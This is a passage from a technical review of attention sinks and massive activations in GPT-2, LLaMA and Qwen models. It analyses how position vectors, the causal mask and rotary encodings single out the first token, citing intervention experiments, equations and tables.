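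Dial also traced the increase through the block's steps. After normalization, the block projects the first token's vector into its wider hidden space, where only a few units become strongly active. The output matrix's weights for channel 447 match the pattern of these active units, so the products of weights and activations add up instead of cancelling. The block's bias pushes the channel further in the same direction.

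The weights leading to channel 447 are also exceptionally large. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, so a weight stays large only if gradient updates keep enlarging it. Dial concludes that there was considerable pressure during training to increase this channel's value. This is indirect evidence that a high value there lowered the prediction error, at least given the rest of the model at the time.

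A feed-forward block applies the same weights at every position, and they raise channel 447 at ordinary tokens too. They raise it far more at position 0 because of the input the block receives there.

### Why heads respond to the extreme value

GPT-2 adds trained bias vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to its queries and keys. The score that a token at position $i$ gives to a token at position $j$, before scaling, is therefore a product of two sums and expands into four terms:

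$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + x_i W_Q b_K^\top + b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top + b_Q b_K^\top$$

Here, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the normalized vectors that the head receives, written as rows. The term $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ compares the two tokens. The terms $x_i W_Q b_K^\top$ and $b_Q b_K^\top$ do not contain $x_j$, so for a given query they add the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels them. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) point out that the key bias $b_K$ therefore has no effect on the attention weights.

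That leaves the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

which depends only on the token that receives the attention. If $\Delta_j$ is large, the token at position $j$ attracts attention from every query, whatever the query's content.

A calculation with invented weights shows how one huge channel can produce this effect. LayerNorm turns a single value of 3,000 among 768 channels into about 27, before applying the gain. Suppose the vector $b_Q W_K^\top$ of some head has the entry 1.2 in channel 447 and the other channels cancel out. The first token then has $\Delta_0 = 27 \times 1.2 = 32.4$, and an ordinary token with 0.5 in this channel has $\Delta_j = 0.6$. GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, so they divide all scores by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, which leaves 4.05 and 0.075. The softmax turns the difference between them into a factor of $e^{3.975} \approx 53$. If a query can attend to the first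 token and 29 others, and the comparison term is the same for all of them, the first token receives 53/(53 + 29), or 65%, of the attention.

If a second query matches one of the 29 tokens well, so that the comparison term adds 10 to that token's score, the division by 8 means that its factor rises from 1 to about 3.5. The first token still receives 63%. Without $\Delta$, it would have received 3% from the first query and slightly less from the second.

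Ran-Milo and colleagues found this arrangement in the trained model. They examined layers 4 to 11, counted from 1, because attention sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last. Across all heads in these layers, $\Delta_0$ was far larger than $\Delta_j$ at other positions. The key computed from $\text{EPE}_0$ pointed in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from the other EPEs tended to point away from it. The feed-forward block writes its extreme values into channels 138, 378 and 447, and the entries of $b_Q W_K^\top$ were also larger in these channels than elsewhere.

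Dial reached a similar result by looking at the queries. From layer 4 onwards, nearly all queries had a positive dot product with the key weights for channel 447. In one head, including the key bias made the first token's score negative for most queries, but no other token scored higher. As the expansion above shows, the key bias lowered every token's score by the same amount, which doesn't change the result of the softmax.

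### Changing one part at a time

These measurements show that the parts fit together, but not that the sink depends on them. To test that, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the running model in nine ways and compared each altered version with the original. Their 300 texts were 100 film-review excerpts, 100 school mathematics problems and 100 programming tasks, all cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that the last 20 tokens gave to position 0 in layers 4 to 11. If these tokens had spread their attention evenly, the average would have been about 0.034.

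| Change to the model | Attention to position 0 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Replace $p_0$ by $p_1$ at the input | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap $\text{EPE}_0$ and $\text{EPE}_1$ after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw vectors $p_0$ and $p_1$ at the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the token embedding at position 0 to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
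| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Zero the key weights for channels 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100.0% |

In GPT-2, the effects of token and position can be clearly separated, whereas BERT's design confounds them. Setting the first token's embedding to zero, which leaves only $p_0$ as its input, hardly changes the sink. If the token is kept but $p_0$ is replaced by $p_1$, the sink disappears, and position 0 receives only half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

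The two swaps need more explanation, because the same exchange of raw vectors would have a large effect at the input. Ran-Milo and colleagues carried out both swaps on the output of the first feed-forward block. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its outputs at positions 0 and 1, and $\hat u_0$ and $\hat u_1$ are vectors of length 1 in the directions to be exchanged, the swap is

$$m_0 \leftarrow m_0 - \alpha \hat u_0 + \alpha \hat u_1, \qquad m_1 \leftarrow m_1 + \alpha \hat u_0 - \alpha \hat u_1, \qquad \alpha = m_0 \cdot \hat u_0$$

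The number $\alpha$ measures how much of the direction $\hat u_0$ the output $m_0$ contains. At this stage the block has already processed $p_0$ and written the outliers into its output, so swapping the raw directions leaves the outliers almost unchanged, and the later layers respond to them as before. Swapping the EPE directions removes the outliers from position 0. Replacing $p_0$ at the input has much the same effect, because the block never receives the vector that makes it produce outliers.

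Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that later layers depend on the processed signal and not on the raw vector. The raw swap alone is weak evidence for this, because the formula changes only the block's output, while the residual connection carries another copy of $p_0$ around the block and keeps it in the stream. The EPE swap is stronger evidence, because attention to position 0 fell almost exactly to an even share although that copy of $p_0$ was still there.

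All of these results concern attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not report how large channel 447 was after each change, so the table gives only indirect evidence of what happened to the extreme values. Dial also tested the connection between the channel and attention by scaling the channel itself up or down.

### Moving the sink in GPT2-XL

If $p_0$ creates the sink, moving it to another position should move the sink too. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that their transplant moved the sink, but their table covers only position 0. Gu and colleagues had already measured the sink at both position 0 and a later position $t$ in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2. At the input, they either replaced $p_0$ with the vector of position $t$ or swapped the two. The figures are sink rates with their usual threshold of 0.3.

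| Position $t$ | Replace $p_0$ by $p_t$: sink rate at 0 | Swap $p_0$ and $p_t$: sink rate at 0 | Swap $p_0$ and $p_t$: sink rate at $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20% | 1.44% | 57.63% |
| 9 | 2.36% | 3.73% | 54.48% |
| 14 | 7.73% | 6.78% | 52.81% |
| 19 | 10.63% | 8.95% | 51.70% |
| 24 | 10.97% | 9.42% | 51.13% |

The unaltered model had a sink rate of 62.28% at position 0. After a swap, most of this moved to the position where $p_0$ had been placed. After a replacement, which removes $p_0$ from the input entirely, the sink rate was zero at position $t$ and low at position 0.

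The baseline of 62.28% is lower than the 77% that GPT2-XL reaches on natural text. It equals the rate Gu and colleagues report for inputs made of one repeated token, so they probably used such inputs here. That would make the test stricter, because only the position vectors and the mask would distinguish one token from another.

When another position vector replaces $p_0$, the sink that remains at position 0 is larger the later the position the replacement comes from, rising from almost no heads to about a tenth of them. This does not fit a simple account in which $p_0$ creates the sink and all other vectors are interchangeable. Gu and colleagues do not explain the increase. The mask is the same in every case, so the difference must come from the vectors, perhaps because one from position 24 is out of place at the start of a text.

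### What remains when a part is missing

Several of the changes in GPT-2 small weakened the sink without removing it. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that their circuit has secondary contributors, which they leave to later work. Kamoda and colleagues' algebra suggests what some of them might be.

Setting $b_Q$ to zero left 45% of the sink, although it removes $\Delta_j$ completely. Each query also contains a second constant, $\beta W_Q$, because LayerNorm adds its bias $\beta$ to every vector before the head multiplies it by $W_Q$. Kamoda and colleagues combine the two constants into one effective bias, $\beta W_Q + b_Q$. When only $b_Q$ is set to zero, $\beta W_Q$ remains and may sustain part of the sink. Dial's finding that the residual streams of different tokens are very similar in direction is consistent with this explanation, because any component that all tokens share also acts like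 a bias.

Normalization may also explain why 65% of the sink remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights for the three outlier channels. The extreme values no longer contribute to the key directly, but they still inflate the denominator in LayerNorm and so shrink everything else in the first token's vector. $\Delta_0$ would then be close to zero, which is still higher than $\Delta_j$ at other positions if those values are negative, as the direction of their EPEs would suggest.

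The model without feed-forward blocks is harder to interpret. It has no processed position signal, yet position 0 received 0.283 of the attention, eight times an even share. The raw vector $p_0$ may therefore be able to attract attention by itself. But removing these blocks badly damages GPT-2, so its attention may not be good evidence about the intact model.

### A separate effect in the first layer

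Kamoda and colleagues describe how GPT-2 might turn its first position vector into an extreme value. They studied the first attention block, which comes before any feed-forward block and therefore before channels 138, 378 and 447 have their extreme values. The vectors there are sums of a token embedding and a position vector, so the researchers could split the attention score into terms for tokens and terms for positions, and calculate these from the trained weights without running the model on any text.

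They found that the entries of $p_0$ vary far more than those of other position vectors. This matters because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation. In the first layer, the part of the score that depends only on the position $j$ of the attended token is

$$T^p_j = \frac{b^{QK} p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

where $b^{QK}$ combines the effective query bias with the key matrix, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the token's input vector. At position 0 the numerator is negative, so a large $\sigma_0$ brings the term closer to zero and thereby raises it. For instance, if the numerator were −6 at two positions, and $\sigma$ were 1 at the first token and 0.2 at the other, the terms would be −6 and −30. After the division by 8, the first token would have an advantage of 3, which the softmax turns into a factor of 20.

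Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an "if-then" condition, since normalization raises the score only if the attended token is the first. The condition is built into the input vector, so it applies to all heads and all queries. But it doesn't guarantee a sink, because in many heads $T^p_j$ also rises steadily with position, which favours the most recent tokens. In one head, the first token stood out when Kamoda and colleagues looked at $T^p_j$ alone. Once they included the other positional term and applied the softmax, nearby tokens had overtaken it at position 500. This agrees with the general observation that sinks are weak in early layers.

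The evidence here is less direct than that for the later layers. Kamoda and colleagues calculated the effect from the weights and checked the preference for nearby tokens on real text, but they did not rescale $p_0$ to see whether the attention changed. If they are right, $p_0$ can attract attention in the first layer by its size alone, and the feed-forward blocks then turn it into the outlier channels that attract attention in later layers. Its size might also explain why the token at position 0 matters so little. When $p_0$ is much larger than the token embedding, the token contributes little to their normalized sum.

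### Position vector or causal mask

GPT-2 could distinguish the first token by its position vector $p_0$ or by the causal mask. Both cues always occur together in the texts the model processes, so only an intervention can separate them.

The causal mask stayed in place in the experiments above. When Ran-Milo and colleagues put $p_1$ at position 0, the token there still had no predecessors and was visible to all the others, but it attracted almost no attention. When Gu and colleagues moved $p_0$ to position 4, the token there had four predecessors and became the sink in most heads. A trained GPT-2 therefore recognizes its first token by the position vector. Being first under the mask is neither sufficient nor necessary for a token to become the sink in these models.

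The mask may have a slight influence when nothing else distinguishes position 0. This was the case when all position vectors were removed, and position 0 still received 0.099, about three times an even share. However, GPT-2 was never trained on such inputs, and this result had the largest margin of error in the table.

Intervening on a trained model cannot show how $p_0$ became unusual during training, but the mask may have contributed. All later tokens can attend to position 0, so $p_0$ can affect every prediction in a text, and training adjusts it based on all of them. This gives it more influence on the training loss than any other position vector. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues found that the vector for the final position varies unusually little. They suspect it was undertrained, because the model had no next token to predict there. The mask would make this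 worse by preventing the final position from affecting any other prediction, which leaves its vector with the least influence on the training loss.

Training can also produce a sink in a model that has no position vectors. Gu and colleagues trained language models of about 60 million parameters that differed in their position encoding. The first token had a sink rate of 33.13% with learned position vectors and 20.35% with no position encoding. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

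Ran-Milo and colleagues apply the same caveat to their whole circuit. Many models with strong sinks have no query bias, and earlier studies found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without position encodings. Each part is therefore unnecessary in some models, even though removing it from GPT-2 does damage. They suggest that the sink reflects "a structural computational necessity" that training meets with whatever parts the architecture has.

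Their experiments do not test this suggestion. They examined one small model only after training, and they explicitly leave open whether the sink is useful. Sinks would also recur across architectures if the softmax and the mask tended to produce them whether or not they were useful. The recurrence of sinks is even weaker evidence about extreme values, since a sink does not require them. Models that add no position vector to the stream lack the starting point of the GPT-2 circuit, so attention has to supply the signal for an extreme value at the first token.

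## How the causal mask marks the first token

LLaMA and Qwen models add no position vector to the residual stream, so only attention can make the first token different from the others. Researchers have traced the difference to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. They disagree about which property of the first token's attention output the next blocks respond to.

### One value vector instead of an average

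At position 0, the softmax has a single score to turn into a weight, and the result is 1 whatever the score. The first token's query therefore has no effect on its output, and neither does the rotation that rotary encoding applies to it. Each head returns the token's own value vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out that the whole attention block then reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$\text{Attn}(x_0) = x_0 \sum_h W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} = x_0 W_{VO}$$

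Here $x_0$ is the first token's normalized vector, written as a row, and $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $h$. Each layer has its own $W_{VO}$, which is the same for every text. The block adds $x_0 W_{VO}$ to the stream, so when Lee (2025) writes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that attention never updates the first token, this is true only in the sense that other tokens contribute nothing.

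Every later token receives a weighted average of several value vectors, and an average varies less than the values that go into it. Suppose the value vectors of four tokens have the entries 2, −1, 1 and −2 in some channel. The first token's output in that channel is 2, while the fourth token's is 0 if it attends evenly to all four. In another text, the first token's entry might be −3 or 1, but the fourth token's would probably be close to 0 again.

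This effect doesn't depend on training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that a transformer with random, frozen weights and no position embeddings encodes position strongly, through the variance of its attention output, which shrinks at later positions. They found that the shrinkage persists in a fully trained model.

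Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, measured the variance of the value aggregation in LLaMA2-7B's second layer, whose feed-forward block produces the massive activations. They fed the model sequences of random tokens, computed each channel's variance across sequences at each position, and averaged over the channels. Position 0 had by far the highest variance, which dropped sharply over the following positions. They used random tokens because a BOS token at the start would have made the first output identical in every sequence, with a variance of zero.

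The first token still had much higher variance than the rest after the output matrix mapped these results back into the residual stream, although the matrix could in principle have erased the difference. Li and colleagues found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.32 between a channel's variance at the first token and the size of the matrix's weights for that channel. This means that in about 66% of channel pairs, the channel with the higher variance also had the larger weights.

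They also found that output variance differs greatly between heads, and is higher in heads that focus on a few tokens than in heads that spread their attention widely. We would expect this if averaging causes the drop, since a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token does hardly any averaging.

### The cone model

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, calculate how much averaging shortens the attention output. The hidden states of a trained model are not scattered evenly in all directions but lean towards a common one. The calculation therefore assumes that all value vectors have length 1 and form the same angle with a common axis $u$, so that they lie on a cone:

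$$v_i = \alpha u + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\; s_i$$

The number $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between each value vector and the axis. The vector $s_i$ has length 1, is perpendicular to $u$ and points in a random direction, chosen independently for each token. Each value vector thus has a part that all tokens share, $\alpha u$, and a part specific to the token.

A head with attention weights $p_i$ outputs $c = \sum_i p_i v_i$. The squared length of $c$ is

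$$\|c\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2\,(v_i \cdot v_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The product of a value vector with itself is 1. For two different tokens the specific parts cancel on average, which leaves $\alpha^2$. The weights sum to 1, so the products $p_i p_j$ for different tokens sum to $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$. Substituting these values gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

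The first term comes from the shared part, which averaging leaves intact. The second comes from the token-specific parts, which shrink as a head spreads its attention. At position 0 the only weight is 1, so $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1$ and the expected squared length is 1, the maximum. A head that attends evenly to $n$ tokens has $\sum_i p_i^2 = 1/n$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives these values:

| Tokens averaged | Shared part, squared | Token-specific part, squared | Length of output | Cosine with shared axis |
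|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues measured the length of the first attention block's output in three models, without a BOS token:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
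| LLaMA3.2-3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

The lengths fall steadily, as the model predicts, but less than in the example. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the output at position 64 is 32% shorter than at position 0, compared with 49% in the example. A larger $\alpha$ of about 0.67 would reproduce the total drop under even attention, but it would also give lengths of 0.74 at position 1 and 0.65 at position 4, well below the measured 0.82 and 0.73.

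The slower decline suggests that real heads concentrate their attention. A head that gives 0.9 of its weight to one token has a $\sum_i p_i^2$ of at least 0.81, however long the text. Sparse attention therefore slows the fall of $\sum_i p_i^2$ with length, although Peng and colleagues cite sparsity as a reason to expect the fall. The comparison is rough because the formula describes a single head, while the measured output is the sum of many heads' outputs after another matrix has transformed them.

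### Making a later token attend only to itself

If the first token becomes special because it attends only to itself, any other token should become special under the same restriction. Li and colleagues tested this in LLaMA2-7B by masking the token at position 10 so that it could not attend to any earlier token. They left the attention of all later tokens unchanged. The token at position 10 became a new attention sink, and they report the same result for LLaMA3-8B.

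A research note of April 2026 describes a similar but narrower experiment on Qwen3-8B, which blocked tokens 1, 4 and 8 from attending to earlier tokens in the first two layers only. Later tokens then attended to these tokens about as much as to the first token, whose share of attention fell. Blocking in the first layer alone also reduced the first token's share, but by less.

In Qwen3, the extreme values appear only in the feed-forward block of the seventh layer, according to both the note and Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The blocking result in that model therefore implies that whatever distinguishes a token that has attended only to itself enters the residual stream in the first two layers and persists until the seventh, even though the blocked token could attend to its predecessors normally in the layers between.

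Both experiments show that the mask alone can make a token a sink, even if the token is not first and has no particular identity. They measured attention, not activations, so they only suggest that the token also acquired extreme values.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the extreme values directly, in an experiment that kept the position and varied the token. They placed every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in turn and checked whether it developed massive activations in the intermediate layers:

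| Model | Tokens tested | Share that became extreme |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 32,000 | 99.65% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,256 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 152,064 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 152,064 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 151,936 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 151,936 | 99.93% |

The same tokens rarely became extreme at later positions. Token identity therefore hardly matters at position 0, even though the models receive no position vector. The Qwen3-8B note reports a matching result for attention. When each vocabulary token was placed at the start of 32 texts of 512 tokens, almost all received an average attention of about 0.56, with a few well above or below.

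Most of the tokens in the vocabulary probe that do not develop extreme activations at position 0 are rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings are still close to their random initial values. Like any token at position 0, they attend only to themselves, so an unmixed attention output is not enough to produce extreme activations. The embedding must also have something that training gives to nearly all tokens, perhaps the component that they share.

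### Length, direction or distance from the mean

Blocking a token's view of its predecessors gives it all the peculiarities of the first token at once. Its attention output becomes longer, departs further from the average and contains only its own value vector. Li and colleagues therefore designed a second intervention to separate some of these properties. They computed the mean value vector $\mu$ of each layer from random tokens, and then changed the attention output $o_k$ of the token at position 10:

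$$o_k' = \mu + \lambda\,(o_k - \mu)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, nothing changes. A larger $\lambda$ moves the output further from the mean in the direction it already deviates. As Li and colleagues increased $\lambda$, token 10 became a dominant sink. As a control, they multiplied the whole output $o_k$ by $\lambda$, and no sink formed.

The two versions differ by the term $(\lambda-1)\mu$, since $\mu + \lambda(o_k - \mu) = \lambda o_k - (\lambda-1)\mu$. The control enlarges both the mean and the deviation, while the successful intervention enlarges only the deviation. In the cone model, the mean is the shared part $\alpha u$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token that attends evenly to 11 tokens has an output of length 0.56 that lies close to the shared axis (cosine 0.89). Enlarging only the deviation by $\lambda = \sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ gives the output the same length (1) and cosine (0.5) as the first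 token's. Multiplying the whole output by 3.3 raises its length to 1.87, almost twice the first token's, but leaves the cosine at 0.89.

A long attention output is therefore not enough to make a token a sink, and there are two other reasons to doubt that length is the cause. First, the feed-forward block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so the length of the attention output matters only relative to the rest of the stream. Second, length differs little between neighbouring tokens. In LLaMA3.1-8B, the output at position 1 is only 6% shorter than at position 0, so even a block that responded to the square of the length would respond only 11% less. Yet in the vocabulary probe, nearly every token produced massive activations at position 0 and seldom did at later positions.

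Peng and colleagues are inconsistent about whether variance or length marks the first token. In one passage they cite the control experiment and conclude that the common condition is elevated variance, not magnitude. In another they call the difference in length the signal that the feed-forward blocks detect and amplify. The two are related in their formula, where the shared part contributes $\alpha^2$ at every position, so the first token's extra length comes entirely from its token-specific part.

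They also argue that because the first token's output is unmixed, it "preserves its direction more reliably across inputs", whereas averaging makes any shared directional component less consistent. The cone model implies the opposite: the first token's direction should be the least predictable. Averaging cancels the token-specific parts and leaves $\alpha u$, so averaged outputs lie closer to the shared axis, as the last column of the model's table shows, and therefore closer to each other. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine between the outputs of two unrelated texts is about 0.25 at position 0, but 0.57 when each head averages 4 tokens and 0.96 when it averages 64.

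They measured a stable direction, but at a later stage. In LLaMA3.1-8B without a BOS token, they compared the first token's state in each of 1,024 texts with its average over all of them. The cosine similarity was close to 1 after two layers, and they describe the direction as relatively stable after the first layer. By then a feed-forward block has already processed the attention output, so the stability could come from that block instead of the mask.

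Reports differ on how early the direction settles. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the first token's representation as "directionally rigid" before the layer that amplifies it. But in LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the states of tokens with massive activations differed from one another just before amplification and became nearly identical only afterwards. The findings may differ because Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared delimiters as well as first tokens, and because LLaMA2-7B amplifies in its second layer, which leaves fewer layers for a common direction to form than in a model that amplifies in its seventh.

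### Why a fixed matrix does not settle the matter

Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the first token's role to the matrix $W_{VO}$. An early feed-forward block produces extreme outputs when its input aligns with a trigger direction, and in their view $W_{VO}$ turns nearly every first token towards that direction. This would explain why first tokens behave alike across texts. It is less clear why later tokens should behave differently, because their outputs pass through the same matrices.

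In the first layer of a model with rotary encoding, a token's value vector doesn't depend on its position. If all heads used the same weights $a_{ij}$, the output for the token at position $i$ would be

$$\text{Attn}(x_i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{VO}$$

Each term $x_j W_{VO}$ is the vector that token $j$ would receive at position 0. If all these vectors had a component of at least 5 along the trigger direction, their weighted average would too. So a matrix that pushed nearly all first tokens towards the trigger would also push nearly all later tokens towards it.

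Real heads use different weights, which depend on the tokens' content. A head may learn to attend mostly to tokens whose value vectors point away from the trigger direction. At position 0 it can attend only to the first token, so it passes on that token's value vector whatever its direction. Selective heads could therefore give first tokens a common direction that later tokens lack. The cone model cannot represent this effect because it treats weights and value vectors as independent.

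Some evidence from Peng and colleagues fits this possibility. They examined the first layer's feed-forward block in LLaMA3.1-8B, after its up-projection but before its output. After they subtracted the contribution of attention head 29, the states from position 0 formed a cluster in a two-dimensional plot. Because the up-projection is linear, the cluster suggests that first tokens already share something before the nonlinear step. However, the evidence is visual, and the block normally also receives head 29's output. A unit whose weights are insensitive to that output could still use the shared component, but they do not identify one.

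### The signal that remains

The distance between the first token's attention output and the mean value vector is the property that holds up best in these tests. Li and colleagues call this property variance, but variance is a statistic over many texts, and a feed-forward block processes one vector at a time. When every text starts with a BOS token, the first output is the same in every text, yet the sink still forms. The block can respond to how far the first output lies from the mean in a single text, and that distance can be large even if the output never changes.

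(The word has a further meaning in *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), which reports that a sink token has hidden states of much higher variance than other tokens and value vectors of much lower variance. These are observations about a token that is already a sink. If the variance there is the spread across a vector's channels, the high figure for hidden states could simply reflect the massive activations themselves.)

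The amplification experiment leaves some doubt even about whether distance from the mean is the cue. Li and colleagues subtracted one mean $\mu$ for all positions. If selective heads give token 10 an average output that differs from $\mu$, then $o_k - \mu$ contains a constant offset as well as the random deviation, and $\lambda$ enlarges both. So the experiment does not exclude a fixed direction as part of the cue. They also report $\lambda = 30$ for LLaMA3-8B and describe no scaling control. In the cone model, with even attention over 11 tokens, a factor of 30 would make the token-specific part about nine times as large as the first token's. A sink forming under such a strong change doesn't prove that the much smaller natural difference is enough.

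The deviations point in a different direction for each token, but they also have to produce the same extreme channels every time. A SwiGLU feed-forward block could in principle do this. Suppose a unit's gate and up weights are the same, so that both projections of the input equal $z$. The unit then outputs $z \cdot \text{SiLU}(z) = z^2/(1+e^{-z})$, which is never negative. If $z$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the average output for a given magnitude is exactly $z^2/2$, so doubling the deviation would quadruple the average. A single unit responds much more strongly to a positive $z$ than to a negative one, but many such units with different weights could write their outputs into one common direction. Their total would then grow with the size of the deviation, largely regardless of where the deviation points.

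The first layer's block could turn a large deviation into a weak common mark in this way. In the next attention block, the first token would keep its full mark because it attends only to itself, while the second token would receive at most a share of it. A later feed-forward block could then amplify the mark. This sequence would reconcile the high variance that Li and colleagues measured with the stable direction that Peng and colleagues observed one or two layers later. The sequence is an inference from their results, and none of these studies has traced it unit by unit.

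The Qwen3-8B note looked for the cue itself and did not find it. Its masking experiment confirmed that making a token attend only to itself creates a sink, but the note reports no significant change in the first token's activation as a result. In particular, it found no outlier channel that would cause the massive activations or the sink.

This negative result would be expected if the cue is spread over many channels. In a cone model with 4,096 dimensions and $\alpha = 0.5$, a typical entry of the token-specific part is about 0.014 at the first token and 0.007 at a token that averages four value vectors. An entry of 0.01 would be unremarkable at either, so one could not identify the first token from any single channel. The sum of the squared entries, however, would be 0.75 at the first token and about 0.19 at the other, with little variation from text to text. A search for individual outlier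 channels would miss this difference. However, the note describes its studies as preliminary, and its result is equally compatible with a cue that nobody has yet proposed.

### When training provides another marker

The causal mask makes the first token distinguishable in every decoder, even before training, but a trained model need not use this cue to place its sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* describes models given a fixed placeholder token at a chosen position throughout pre-training. The sink stayed on the first token when the placeholder was more than about 16 tokens from the start, but moved away when the placeholder was closer, even though the first token still attended only to itself.

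Gu and colleagues likewise found that changing the loss function or the distribution of the training data can shift the sink away from position 0. The causal mask's effect on the first token's attention output makes that token easy to single out during training, but whether the model builds its sink there also depends on the data and the loss.

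## What rotary encodings contribute

The causal mask distinguishes the first token in every decoder, but LLaMA and Qwen models also encode position with rotary encodings. With fixed weights, these encodings cannot change the first token's hidden state. They could still affect how much attention that token receives, the hidden states of later tokens, and the weights learned in training.

### Why rotation does not reach the first token's state

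Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of channels and turns every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If pair $i$ of a token at position $m$ has the entries $x$ and $y$, the rotation $R_i(m)$ turns them into

$$R_i(m)\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x\cos m\theta_i - y\sin m\theta_i \\ y\cos m\theta_i + x\sin m\theta_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d_h}$$

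where $d_h$ is the number of channels in the head and $b$, the base, is 10,000 in LLaMA2. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, with every token, and each further pair turns more slowly than the one before. When a query at position $m$ meets a key at position $n$, the absolute positions cancel:

$$\big(R_i(m)\,q_i\big)^\top R_i(n)\,k_i = q_i^\top R_i(n-m)\,k_i$$

The head adds these products over all pairs to obtain the score. It does not rotate the value vectors.

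Rotary encodings affect attention only through the scores. The token at position 0 has a single score, which always receives a weight of 1, so each head returns the token's own unrotated value vector. The other steps in the layer process each token separately, so the first token leaves the first layer with the same vector it would have in a model without rotation. The same argument applies to every later layer.

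Changing the base, renumbering the positions or removing the rotation altogether in a trained LLaMA model would leave the massive activation at the first token exactly the same. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, describe the first token's path through the layers as a closed system that depends only on its embedding. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the length of the token's vector grows from 1.1 at the input to about 593 in the middle layers. These vectors were identical across eight texts that began with the same BOS token.

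The argument doesn't apply to later tokens, because their attention weights depend on rotation. Rotation therefore affects how thoroughly they mix with their predecessors, and perhaps whether their activations also become extreme. The argument also doesn't establish how much attention the first token receives, which depends on the angle between its rotated key and the rotated queries of later tokens. It doesn't cover training either. The weights that turn the first token's vector into an extreme one developed with rotation in place, and might have developed differently without it.

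### Giving the first token another index

In standard RoPE, the first token has a rotation angle of zero, but this can't be what distinguishes it, because the zero is only a convention. Attention scores depend only on differences between positions, so numbering the positions from 100 would rotate the first token's query and key like all the others but leave every score unchanged. This is a problem for the argument in Ruscio's (2025) NeurIPS presentation that position encoding supplies the asymmetry behind attention sinks by making the unrotated first token unique and a stable target for attention.

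Changing the index of one token while leaving the others alone is more informative, since this does alter the scores. The research note on Qwen3-8B reports that giving the first token a later position's index didn't weaken its sink, and that giving a later token the first index didn't create a new one.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five models in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. They used 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens without a BOS token, and rotated the first token's key as if it were at a random position between 1 and 63. In a second experiment, they left the rotation unchanged and forced the token at position 15 to attend only to itself in all layers. The table gives sink rates in per cent, using the usual threshold of 0.3.

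| Model | Position 0, unaltered | Position 0, key re-indexed | Position 15, unaltered | Position 15, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

Re-indexing hardly matters in four of the models. In Mistral it more than quadruples the sink rate, so the orientation of the first key makes a difference there. The rate could not have fallen much, because without a BOS token Mistral has almost no sink at position 0. Under a stricter threshold, re-indexing also has a small effect in Qwen2-7B, where the share of heads that give the first token more than half of their attention falls from 61% to 53%.

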